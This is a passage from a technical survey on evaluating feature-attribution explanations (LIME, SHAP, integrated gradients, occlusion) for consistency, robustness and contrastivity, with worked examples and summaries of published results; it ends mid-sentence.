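Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, build a check for output-completeness into training. Their LSTM predicts the next activity in a case and also outputs a set $S$ of input values as its explanation. The explanation is sufficient if the prediction usually stays the same when those values are fixed and the others vary:

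$$\Pr\big[c(z) = c(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big] \ge \delta$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $z$ is a version with new values outside $S$, and $\delta$ is the required probability. Each training step runs the network twice:

1. The network predicts the next activity and gives each input value a number between 0 and 1. Values that score at least 0.5 form the explanation.
2. Random draws replace the other values, and the network predicts again. Training penalises a changed prediction, and also penalises large explanations.

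The network learns to produce these explanations during training, so they are not strictly post-hoc. Bassan and colleagues compared them with explanations that Anchors produced for an ordinary LSTM, with a limit of ten minutes per prediction. They checked each explanation by drawing new values from a uniform distribution for everything outside it. The last column is for a version with a weaker penalty on size.

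| Log | Anchors: explanation found (%) | Anchors: sufficient, of those found (%) | Self-explaining: sufficient (%) | Self-explaining, weaker penalty: sufficient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk tickets | 95.26 | 16.52 | 41.36 | 73.68 |
| Loan applications | 25.60 | 16.22 | 63.54 | 63.54 |
| IT incidents at Volvo | 4.26 | 52.17 | 48.01 | 60.59 |
| Loan offers | 100.00 | 8.78 | 67.35 | 80.80 |

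The self-explaining model gives far more sufficient explanations overall, and it is faster. For loan applications, it took an average of 0.004 seconds per explanation, compared with 291 seconds for Anchors. It raised accuracy from 0.669 to 0.799 on helpdesk tickets but lowered it from 0.755 to 0.718 on loan offers.

Part of the self-explaining network's advantage probably comes from the test, because the network was trained on randomly refilled inputs and the ordinary LSTM was not. The test inputs may therefore have been out of distribution for the LSTM. Training also rewards the self-explaining network for ignoring whatever it leaves out of the explanation. Like mask training, this approach doesn't help with a model already in use.

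Every explanation automatically includes the position number of each event, up to the length of the longest case. For helpdesk tickets, that length is 15 and the average explanation has 16.08 values, so the network apparently selected only about one value itself. For the Volvo incidents, the length is 123 and the average is 125.05 values. With the weaker penalty, the averages rise to 22.61 and 164.08. Many of the shorter explanations therefore contain little information beyond where in the case the prediction was made.

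## Consistency: does the same case get the same explanation?

An explanation method is consistent if its explanation stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. LIME can be inconsistent even when it is run twice on the same insurance claim with the same model, producing two different lists of important events. Papers differ on which changes are relevant, so "consistency" refers to several different requirements.

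### Three demands and a rival definition

| Demand | What should agree |
|---|---|
| Repeatability | Several runs of one method on the same input and model |
| Implementation invariance | Explanations of two models that give the same output for every input |
| Agreement across training runs | Explanations of models that started training from different random seeds but reason alike |

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, use "consistency" to mean repeatability. They argue that if one input gets several very different explanations, any one of them is unlikely to be correct. Nauta and colleagues also count implementation invariance as consistency, and observe that papers usually treat repeatability as a design choice and don't measure it.

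The third demand, "rationale consistency", comes from *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020). The more similarly two models reason about a text, the more similar their explanations should be. Testing this requires a separate measure of how similarly the models reason.

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, define consistency differently. In their version, two models that make contradictory predictions about an input must have different explanations:

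$$c_i(x) \neq c_j(x) \implies e_i(x) \neq e_j(x)$$

Here $c_i(x)$ is model $i$'s label for the input and $e_i(x)$ is the explanation. They train several models, each on a different part of the data, and measure the distances between explanations of the same input. Their score is high if a single distance threshold separates pairs of models that are both right from pairs in which only one is right. They tested the score on images.

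This requirement is too strict for unsigned importance scores. Suppose two sentiment models both rely on the word "sick" in a review, but one has learned it as slang for "excellent" and the other as an insult. Their predictions contradict each other, but an explanation that highlights "sick" is correct for both.

Consistency has another meaning in the SHAP literature. As Palikhe and colleagues describe it, a feature that becomes more important to the model should also get a higher score, and LIME does not guarantee this.

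### Measures of agreement

In this constructed example, two LIME runs explain the same prediction for an event trace with five activities.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 | A, C, E |
| Run 2 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 | A, C, D |

The two runs share A and C out of the four activities A, C, D and E, so the overlap of their top elements (the Jaccard similarity) is 2/4 = 0.5.

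Dai and colleagues instead average the distance between the first run's scores $e_0$ and those of $m$ further runs:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert e_0 - e_j \rVert_1$$

The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.02 for D plus 0.02 for E, or 0.04. The rank correlation between the two runs is 0.9. The runs agree almost perfectly by these two measures but only moderately by the overlap of their top three activities, because D and E have nearly equal scores and swapped places at the cut-off. The overlap matters most if users see only the top three activities.

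### Why repeated runs differ

LIME fits a linear model to random variants of the input. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, does much the same but weights the variants differently. Each run draws different variants, so the fitted coefficients differ between runs. *s-LIME* (2022) also mentions randomness in how some versions of LIME convert their samples back into model inputs.

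The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many model runs. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on a BERT model that classifies restaurant reviews. They explained 500 reviews with five random seeds each and compared the runs in pairs.

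| Method | Samples | Rank correlation | Words shared by the top fives | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.92 |
| KernelSHAP | 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.47 |
| KernelSHAP | 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.40 |
| KernelSHAP | 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.29 |
| Shapley value sampling | 25 | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.72 |

(Shapley value sampling adds the words one at a time in a random order, so each of its 25 samples takes about as many model runs as the review has words.)

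Earlier studies typically used between 25 and 2,000 samples. With 200, two KernelSHAP runs on the same review share about one of their top five words. Yang and colleagues consider a correlation above 0.40 acceptable. Even with 2,000 samples, the correlation on the reviews is just below that level, though it reaches 0.52 on a dataset of sentence pairs.

The average squared difference between scores would have hidden the problem. With 25 samples, it rounds to zero even though the rankings are almost unrelated. The difference can be small just because all the scores are small.

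The variation is worse for long sequences. Yang and colleagues found that agreement had dropped considerably by 20 tokens. They suggest that the label often depends on particular words or phrases, and that a sample may miss some of these when a longer text contains many. A simpler reason is that the linear model needs one coefficient per element. Twenty-five samples cannot determine the coefficients for a 100-word review, and event traces can be far longer.

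Yang and colleagues address this by training a second network to predict the Shapley values directly, using values computed in advance for as few as 5,000 texts. The network takes under 50 milliseconds per text and has no random step, so it always gives the same explanation for the same text, but any errors in that explanation also recur on every run. Fixing LIME's random seed has the same drawback, because it makes every run agree without reducing the sampling error.

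Dai and colleagues are concerned that differences in repeatability between groups could be unfair. Users might run an explanation several times and rely on it only if the results agree. If the results agree more often for men than for women, users will rely on explanations more for men. In tests on three tabular datasets, however, only one of 36 comparisons between groups showed a significant difference in repeatability, no more than expected by chance.

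### LIME and SHAP on event logs

In *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested the repeatability of both methods on three event logs, from a manufacturer, a hospital treating sepsis and a lender. XGBoost models predicted how each case would end. The researchers generated ten explanations per case and calculated two scores.

"Stability by subset" compares the ten top-ranked features in each run:

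$$1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i^2}{\frac{k}{d}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $k$ is the number selected in each run, and $s_i^2$ is the variance across runs of a variable that is 1 when feature $i$ is selected and 0 otherwise. Identical selections score 1, and random selections score about 0 because the measure corrects for chance. In the constructed example, the two runs each select three of five activities and score only 0.17, because any two such selections share at least one activity. If the trace had 100 different activities, the same two selections would score 0.66.

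"Stability by weight" uses the mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ of each feature's score across runs:

$$1 - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\sigma_i^2}{|\mu_i|}$$

This formula is flawed because its result depends on the scale of the scores. If a feature scores 0.2 in one run and 0.4 in another, its stability is 0.97. If both scores were ten times larger, its stability would be 0.67, although the proportional disagreement would be the same. A feature whose average score is close to zero can also dominate the result.

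SHAP scored 1.00 on both measures throughout, probably because of the type of model. SHAP has an exact version for models built from decision trees, such as XGBoost, that needs no sampling. Velmurugan and colleagues do not name the version they used, but the perfect scores and run times of under a second per explanation fit the exact one. The result is therefore weak evidence of how consistent SHAP is on neural networks, where it usually needs sampling.

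LIME's results depended on how the researchers turned the traces into features. They either counted how often each activity occurred or used separate features for each position in the trace. They also trained either one model for all traces or a separate model for each trace length.

| Models and features | Hospital: subset | Hospital: weight | Lender: subset | Lender: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
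| One model, counts | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| One model per length, counts | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| One model per length, positions | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Velmurugan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to the number of features. Models that used positions had up to 1,654 features, compared with at most 274 for models that used counts, and a sample of fixed size represents the possible inputs less well as the number of features grows. This explanation fits most of the table, but the hospital's lowest subset score comes from a model that used counts.

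They also tested correctness. For each case, they took the 10% of features that appeared most often in the ten explanations and gave them new values outside the range that the explanation had linked to the prediction. They then measured the relative change in the predicted probability. The average change ranged from about 0.26 to 0.56 across combinations of log, features and method, which they describe as low to moderate. SHAP usually did slightly better than LIME. They did not compare these results with the effect of changing randomly chosen features, so it is hard to tell how good the figures are.

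Repeatability and correctness were not clearly related. LIME was least repeatable on the hospital log, but its explanations there were about as faithful as on the other logs. Velmurugan and colleagues think that pooling ten explanations compensated for the variation between them, and they suggest doing this in practice when there is time. A single LIME explanation of a hospital case could be less faithful than the pooled explanations they tested.

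### Perfect agreement without information

A procedure that always scores the first event 1 and every other event 0 is perfectly repeatable, satisfies implementation invariance and gives models trained from different seeds the same explanation. It is worthless because its scores don't depend on the model. Only the definitions in *A Diagnostic Study* and by Fel and colleagues penalize it, because they also require explanations to differ in some cases.

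Real methods can have a milder form of this fault. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compares surrogates on tabular data and finds that LIME's usual linear model and a simple decision tree often have stability scores close to 1. The paper attributes much of this stability to inflexibility, since a surrogate that cannot follow the model closely cannot vary much. On a dataset of Californian house prices, the linear surrogate's fidelity was only 0.297, against 0.960 for a more flexible one.

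Velmurugan and colleagues suspect something similar in the manufacturer's log. With position features, LIME was more repeatable there than on the hospital log, even though the traces were longer. The models were badly overfitted, with 92.5% accuracy on training data and 61.8% on new cases, so LIME was probably fitting a line to nearly random labels.

### Same outputs, different mechanisms

Sundararajan and colleagues base their case for implementation invariance on what attribution means. To attribute an output is to divide the credit for it among the inputs, and that definition does not mention how the network is built. Training can also happen to produce different weights for the same function, and they think explanations should not differ because of this.

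They give two small networks as an example, where ReLU is the rectifier:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ give the same output for every input. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zeros, both output 1, and integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both. DeepLIFT gives the same scores as integrated gradients for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$. It calculates scores backward one step at a time, so they depend on whether the network subtracts the 1 before or after the first rectifier. LRP's scores also differ between the two networks.

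Sundararajan and colleagues say that methods like LIME satisfy the axiom because they use only the model's outputs. LIME's explanations still vary from run to run. LRP gives the same explanation every time, but that explanation depends on how the model is implemented. A fair test of the axiom must also apply the explanation method in the same way to both models, as *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) points out.

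Hao's two subsequence networks are a harder case. They classify every string alike, but one counts symbols and the other simulates an automaton, and integrated gradients explained them differently. This does not violate the axiom, which applies only to networks that agree on all possible inputs, including the scaled-down symbols that integrated gradients uses. Those are not strings, and the two networks can behave differently on them. A user who enters only real strings can still ask whether the difference in explanations is a fault.

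One view is that it is inconsistent to explain two networks differently when they give the same answer to every input, since changing a symbol has exactly the same effect on both networks' answers. If two lenders' models made the same decision on every possible application, a rejected applicant would be puzzled to get different reasons from each. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) warns that without this kind of consistency, called implementation invariance, scores may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure instead of its decisions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) likewise notes that the scores may carry information about the architecture.

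The opposing answer is that correct explanations must differ. If an explanation must describe how a network reached its answer, one that fits the counters cannot also fit the automaton. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) assumes the axiom but accepts that one could study attribution methods that depend on the implementation.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) shows that such differences can be measurable, though the paper is not about attribution scores. It compares a system that stores a separate answer for every sum $a + b$ in clock-style arithmetic with $p$ numbers to one that applies a single shared rule. Both systems give the same answers with the same confidence, but changing one stored answer affects a single sum, while changing the rule affects many. Lžičař counts the independent ways in which small changes to each mechanism can alter the predictions,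 and finds $p^2(p-1)$ for the stored answers and $p-1$ for the rule, or 100 and 4 when $p = 5$. The count depends on which changes the researcher allows, so the same trained network can yield either number, and researchers need other evidence to identify its mechanism.

The right answer depends on what the scores are supposed to mean. The two subsequence networks should get the same scores if the scores measure how changes to real strings affect the output. If the scores describe the computation, they may have to differ, but only where the mechanisms use the input elements differently. Both of Lžičař's systems need both $a$ and $b$, so giving the two numbers equal credit could be correct for each system. In Hao's case, integrated gradients doesn't quite fit either purpose, because its scores partly reflect behaviour on inputs that never occur and don't show that one network counts while the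 other tracks states.

### Models trained from different seeds

Separately trained networks rarely compute exactly the same function. Zafar and colleagues call their pairs of text classifiers "almost functionally equivalent" because the two models in each pair agreed on 88% to 98% of predictions. Even on texts where the models agreed, their lists of the top-ranked quarter of words overlapped by only 35% to 82%, depending on the dataset, network and explanation method. For one sentence praising a "suspense yarn", the two lists shared only "at" and "yarn" out of ten words.

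Zafar and colleagues conclude that the methods fail the test, but the results for integrated gradients give reason to doubt this. Apart from numerical error, integrated gradients must give identical scores for identical functions. Yet its overlaps were far from complete, so the models probably differed in ways their labels did not show. Zafar and colleagues mention that texts often contain several words that support the same label. If one model relies on "awful" and the other on "dreadful", two different explanations can both be correct. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) had already suggested that the instability comes partly from the models, and predicted that explanations would keep varying until training became less sensitive to the seed.

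*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tunes 200 language models that differ only in their seeds and keeps those with similar accuracy. It then explains only texts that all the models label alike. It uses LRP, which has no random step, so any differences between explanations must come from training, not sampling error. Even so, models that agree on a label may arrive at it in different ways.

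Rewarding a method for agreement alone is risky. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compares explanations of ten BERT models trained from different seeds. Explanations from its own method, ALTI, agree across the models more than those from gradient-based methods, and the paper concludes that ALTI is more robust. But a method that missed real differences between the models would also score well on agreement.

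Comparing the models with an untrained one helps distinguish these possibilities. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, the new method's top words overlapped by 41% to 56% between models trained from four different seeds, well above their overlap with an untrained model, so some of the agreement depends on what the models learned. Zafar and colleagues found that with plain gradients, the explanations for trained models overlapped no more with each other on average than with those for an untrained model. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the models had learned to rely on the same words.

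## Robustness: do small input changes leave the explanation alone?

A robustness test makes a small change to the input, which a consistency test keeps fixed, and checks that the explanation stays nearly the same if the prediction does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation should also hold for very similar inputs, partly because people may use it to predict what the model will do with them. In one of their examples, slightly altering a photograph of a dog changed the classifier's probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but made the gradient-based explanation look very different.

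### Average, worst-case and relative change

Let $e(x)$ be the list of attribution scores for input $x$. Dai and colleagues use the same average distance as for repeated runs, but compare the explanation of $x$ with those of $m$ noisy copies $x_j$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert e(x) - e(x_j) \rVert_1$$

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, look for the worst case instead. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation anywhere within a distance $r$ of the input:

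$$\max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le r} \lVert e(x') - e(x) \rVert$$

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) reports both the average and the maximum change in an explanation under small input changes. When the maximum is estimated by sampling, the true maximum may be higher.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide by the size of the input change:

$$\max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

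If the scores change by 0.3, the ratio is 3 when the input moved by 0.1 and 30 when it moved by 0.01. No value is ideal, so the ratio is useful only for comparisons. Yeh and colleagues point out that the ratio can be infinite for gradients, which jump in networks built from rectifiers, while max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores are bounded. Dividing by a tiny distance also magnifies LIME's variation between runs. This may partly explain why Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found methods like LIME less robust than gradient-based ones.

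Another difficulty is that the ratio grows with the scale of the scores. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) found higher ratios for BigBird, a transformer for long texts, than for traditional models of clinical notes, but some of that gap could come from larger scores. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use proportional changes to avoid this:

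$$\max_{x'} \frac{\big\lVert \frac{e(x) - e(x')}{e(x)} \big\rVert}{\big\lVert \frac{x - x'}{x} \big\rVert}$$

The inner divisions are done element by element, and the metric considers only inputs $x'$ that have the same predicted label as $x$. The drawback is that a score rising from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as a 900% change, even if both values are too small to matter.

### What counts as small in a sequence

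These formulas suit numeric inputs. For discrete inputs, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest comparing an example only with nearby examples from the test data. Real film reviews rarely differ by only a word or two, so researchers usually edit the text themselves. An edit that looks small can be harmless or can change the correct answer.

| Change | Probably harmless | Possibly decisive |
|---|---|---|
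| Synonym | "film" becomes "movie" | "bad" becomes "wicked", which can be praise |
| Typo | "film" becomes "flim" | "I would not recommend it" becomes "I would now recommend it" |
| Two events swapped | "Send receipt" and "log phone call" | "Approve claim" and "pay claim" |
| Shift in time | A heart recording starts slightly later | One heartbeat arrives early |
| Noise | Every reading changes a little | One reading becomes a spike |

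Changing one letter turns "not" into "now", so the number of edited characters doesn't show whether an edit is trivial or reverses the meaning. Requiring the predicted label to stay the same doesn't solve this, because a model that ignores "not" will give the original and edited sentences the same label.

Measures that compare scores position by position also penalise correct explanations when the input shifts. If a heart recording starts ten readings later, a correct explanation must move by ten readings too.

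*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites a rival definition of robustness that permits changes only to unimportant features. This would exclude the decisive edits, but applying it requires already knowing which features are unimportant, which the explanation is supposed to reveal.

### Attacks on explanations of text classifiers

Random edits may miss the worst case, so researchers have searched for edits that change the explanation as much as possible while keeping the label. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) rank the words by their effect on the prediction and try up to 50 similar words in place of each. They choose the replacement that changes the explanation most without changing the label. The table shows the rank correlation between the original and new integrated-gradients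 explanations for film-review sentences. For the random figures, the replacements are chosen at random from those permitted.

| Words replaced | DistilBERT: random / chosen | RoBERTa: random / chosen | Attack-trained BERT: random / chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.80 / 0.65 | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.53 |
| 40–50% | 0.47 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.36 / 0.14 |

DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and RoBERTa is BERT with more extensive training. For DistilBERT, in the first row, random replacements alone cause more than half of the drop from a perfect correlation, and the search accounts for the rest.

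A model's confidence can change even when its predicted label stays the same. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick", and the model's confidence that the review is negative falls from 0.98 to 0.57, so the explanation should change too. But RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 after four replacements, so falling confidence cannot explain all the results.

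Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, ran a similar search on five datasets and six types of network. In every combination, the search changed gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights more than random synonyms did. Replacements found for one model also affected others, though less strongly. A fixed list of common replacements had some effect without access to the model.

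Many of these replacements are not small. In a news item about a military base, the search replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton" and changed other words too, and the correlation between the original and new explanations dropped to −0.07. The search also commonly replaced "oil" with "tar" and "movie" with "cinematographic". A correct explanation could easily change when a different politician appears or a sentence stops making sense.

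A later attack addresses this by asking a language model for words that fit the context. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, also divide the change in the explanation by the distance between the two texts:

$$k(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{d\big(e(x'),\, e(x)\big)}{d_{\text{text}}(x',\, x)}$$

Here $d$ runs from 0 for perfectly correlated explanations to 1 for exactly opposite ones. The text distance can be the difference in sentence meaning as measured by a neural network, the drop in the text's probability under GPT-2, or the number of new grammatical errors.

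For the sentence "press the delete key", the earlier attack produced "newspaper the delete key", with a correlation of 0.6 and a ratio of 1.1. The new attack produced "hit the delete key", with a correlation of −0.05 and a ratio of 30. This is much better evidence of fragility because the new sentence means the same as the original. The exact ratio is less reliable, since the similarity between the two sentences was 0.98 and a score of 0.99 would have roughly doubled the ratio.

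(Zafar and colleagues also describe their results as a lack of robustness, but they varied the model and left the text alone.)

### Recent tests on language models and time series

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, tested everyday errors instead of attacks. They took 200 texts from each of three datasets and altered each text in 18 ways, applying six kinds of change at three strengths. The changes included typing errors, deleted or shuffled words, synonyms, and translation into German and back. They then ranked the words by occlusion and measured the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the top-ranked word changed.

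| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate when the label stayed the same | Overlap of the top five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama 8B | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Llama 70B | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that large generative models have much more robust explanations than classifiers like BERT. They acknowledge that the effects of size and architecture are hard to separate, since the smallest generative model they tested has over 50 times as many parameters as BERT.

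The flip rate may also contribute to the gap, because its formula identifies the top word by position. If "terrible" is the fifth word and someone deletes the second, "terrible" becomes the fourth word and the formula counts a flip, even though it is still the top word in the explanation. This could inflate the rates for deleted words, which were 0.834 for the BERT-type models and 0.198 for the generative ones. It cannot explain the whole gap, because typing errors mostly leave word positions unchanged, and the generative models' flip rates for those errors were still 72% to 74% lower.

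Ties are a more serious concern. A model that is almost certain of its answer may give the same probability whichever word is missing. Every word then scores zero, and the tie-breaking rule picks the leftmost word both before and after the change, so the explanation would look perfectly robust. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extreme confidence may produce the stability, but their check does not rule this out because it only excludes cases where the label changed.

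They also found that LIME was less robust than occlusion on a subset of BERT's cases, with a flip rate of 0.744 compared with 0.589 for occlusion. Some of LIME's flips would probably have occurred even if the text hadn't changed, so the comparison needs a baseline from repeated runs on unchanged text.

*RobustExplain* (2026) alters users' histories and compares the explanations that language models write for recommendations. Robustness scores were around 0.50, and a model with 70 billion parameters scored about 8% higher than those with 7 or 8 billion. The explanations' length was much more stable than their structure. Because an explanation should respond when a user's preferences really change, the paper does not treat 0.50 as a failure.

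For time series, *TsSHAP* (2023) adapts average sensitivity to forecasting, and *From Movements to Metrics* (2024) applies the relative measures to a network that recognises human activities from skeleton movements. That network receives each movement in three forms, as joint positions, velocities and bones, so the paper calculates three input-relative robustness scores for each explanation method, one per form.

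### Is the method or the model unstable?

Dai and colleagues say that when similar inputs get different explanations, it is not credible that all of them are correct. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Two inputs are nearly the same.
2. The model's outputs for them are nearly the same.
3. The model therefore reasoned in nearly the same way about both.
4. Correct explanations of the two predictions would be nearly the same.
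5. The explanations differ, so at least one is incorrect.

A small input change can change which explanation is correct, even when the model's output barely moves. Suppose a model gives each negative word a strength and outputs the highest one. A review contains "awful" (0.90) and "dreadful" (0.89). Removing "awful" lowers the output by 0.01 and removing "dreadful" does nothing, so occlusion correctly ranks "awful" first. Replacing "awful" with "terrible" (0.88) only lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.89, but "dreadful" now determines the output, so occlusion correctly ranks it first.

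An occlusion score is the difference between two model outputs, so it can change only if at least one of those outputs changes. Apart from ties and shifted positions, the flips that Zhang and colleagues observed must therefore come from the models. Similarly, an exactly calculated gradient changes only if the slope of the model's output changes. LIME and sampled SHAP can add instability of their own.

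Measurements inside language models also suggest that a model's output does not fully show how an input change affected it. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of GPT-2's input with either random tokens or random words. The two changes altered the generated text about equally (0.577 and 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1). But of all the corruptions they tried, random tokens most increased the estimated number of dimensions along which the model's internal states vary. These edits were drastic and the study did not test explanations, so it does not show that replacing one word with a synonym changes a model's reasoning.

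Several tests are meant to separate instability in the model from instability in the explanation method. One is to explain a linear model, in which each input has the same effect everywhere, so any jump in a gradient-like explanation comes from the method. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP were stable on a simple linear classifier but varied considerably on a small neural network trained for the same task. The network's behaviour probably explains part of the difference, though both methods may also approximate a curved function less accurately than a linear one.

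Agarwal and colleagues measure what happens inside the model. They show a small network in which slightly altered inputs keep their label, but some of them have internal representations resembling those of the other class. They argue that explanations should change in such cases. Their "relative representation stability" therefore replaces the input change in the denominator with the change in an internal representation $h$:

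$$\max_{x'} \frac{\big\lVert \frac{e(x) - e(x')}{e(x)} \big\rVert}{\big\lVert \frac{h(x) - h(x')}{h(x)} \big\rVert}$$

Another version divides by the change in the model's raw output scores. It would rate the correct explanations in the "awful" example as unstable, because the output hardly moved. The internal version could rate them as stable, but only if the chosen layer encodes which word was strongest. It can also give a bad method a good score, because internal representations may change in ways that do not affect the output.

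Sinha and colleagues tested explanations of DistilBERT, RoBERTa and a BERT model trained to resist attacks on its predictions. On the film-review sentences, the BERT model's explanations were the least robust of the three. This suggests that stable predictions do not guarantee stable explanations, but the effect of the special training is unclear because the study did not compare the model with an ordinary BERT.

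A more direct approach is to check whether each explanation is correct for its own input. Yeh and colleagues define infidelity as the average squared error when the scores predict the effect of a change $I$ to the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top} e(x) - [S(x) - S(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

If explanations vary much more than the model does around an input, infidelity must provably be large somewhere nearby. This supports counting instability against a method, but only when it exceeds the model's own. It also suggests calculating infidelity at both the original and the changed input. If both explanations predict the model's responses well, the change in the explanation reflects a change in the model's behavior.

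Even a correct explanation can be too unstable for some purposes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think a developer looking for faults may want to see every influence on a prediction, including erratic ones. Someone using the model to learn about the world needs to see the influences that persist across similar inputs, so the explanation may have to be more robust than the model.

### What smoothing hides

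The easiest way to make explanations more robust is to average them over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the explanation then changes by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ times the change in the input, where $G$ is the model's largest gradient and $\sigma$ is the spread of the added noise. Doubling $\sigma$ halves this limit, and with enough noise every input would get nearly the same explanation.

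Suppose a model predicts no delay for insurance claims up to €5,000 and one day of delay for each €1,000 above that. The gradient, in days per €1,000, is 0 for a claim of €4,900 and 1 for a claim of €5,100. Averaging the gradient over all amounts within €1,000 of each claim gives 0.45 and 0.55. These smoothed explanations are nearly equal, but they hide the threshold, and neither matches the model's actual slope at its claim.

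For larger changes, though, the smoothed score is more accurate. Adding €1,000 to the €4,900 claim increases the delay by 0.9 days, and subtracting €1,000 has no effect. The gradient predicts no effect in either case, so its average squared error is 0.405. The smoothed score predicts an increase of 0.45 days in the first case and a decrease of 0.45 days in the second, and its average squared error is half as large.

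Yeh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, smoothing an explanation makes it more robust and lowers its infidelity. On images of handwritten digits, smoothing the plain gradient lowered max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On small colour photographs, smoothing integrated gradients lowered infidelity only from 16.03 to 15.90. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites other work in which smoothing drastically reduced faithfulness. None of the results from Yeh and colleagues concern text, where an embedding with added noise usually matches no word.

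Their results on larger photographs show that the two properties can diverge widely. The explanation with the lowest infidelity, 0.04, had the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33. They had designed it to minimise infidelity, so its low score on that measure was expected. The most robust explanation, with a max-sensitivity of 0.41, was a smoothed version of guided backpropagation, the method that had failed the original parameter randomization check.

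## Contrastivity: does the explanation tell one outcome from another?

A contrastive explanation changes when the outcome to be explained changes, while a robust one stays the same when the prediction does. The idea of contrastivity comes from research on how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017) reviews that research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and argues that people who ask "why this?" usually mean "why this rather than that?", even if they never mention the alternative. Philosophers call this alternative, or rival, the foil.

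Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the questioner expected her to leave the door closed, but not if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too. A contrastive answer can also be much shorter than a full one. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs, without mentioning its eyes or wings.

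Some philosophers disagree that every why-question involves a rival outcome. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think people sometimes just want to know how a fact came about. But users who have a rival outcome in mind need an explanation that addresses it.

### Three demands

Researchers use "contrastivity" for three different demands:

- **Different outcomes get different explanations.** For one review, the explanation of "positive" should differ from the explanation of "negative".
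- **Different inputs get different explanations.** Two unlike reviews should not both get the same generic account.
- **The explanation names what favours one outcome over a given rival.**

A constructed example shows how the last requirement goes beyond the others. A language model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet", and an attribution method reports how much each noun adds to the raw scores of two verbs.

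| | "keys" | "cabinet" |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the score of "are" | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Added to the score of "is" | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Difference | 1.0 | −0.1 |

The cosine similarity of the two explanations, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional, is

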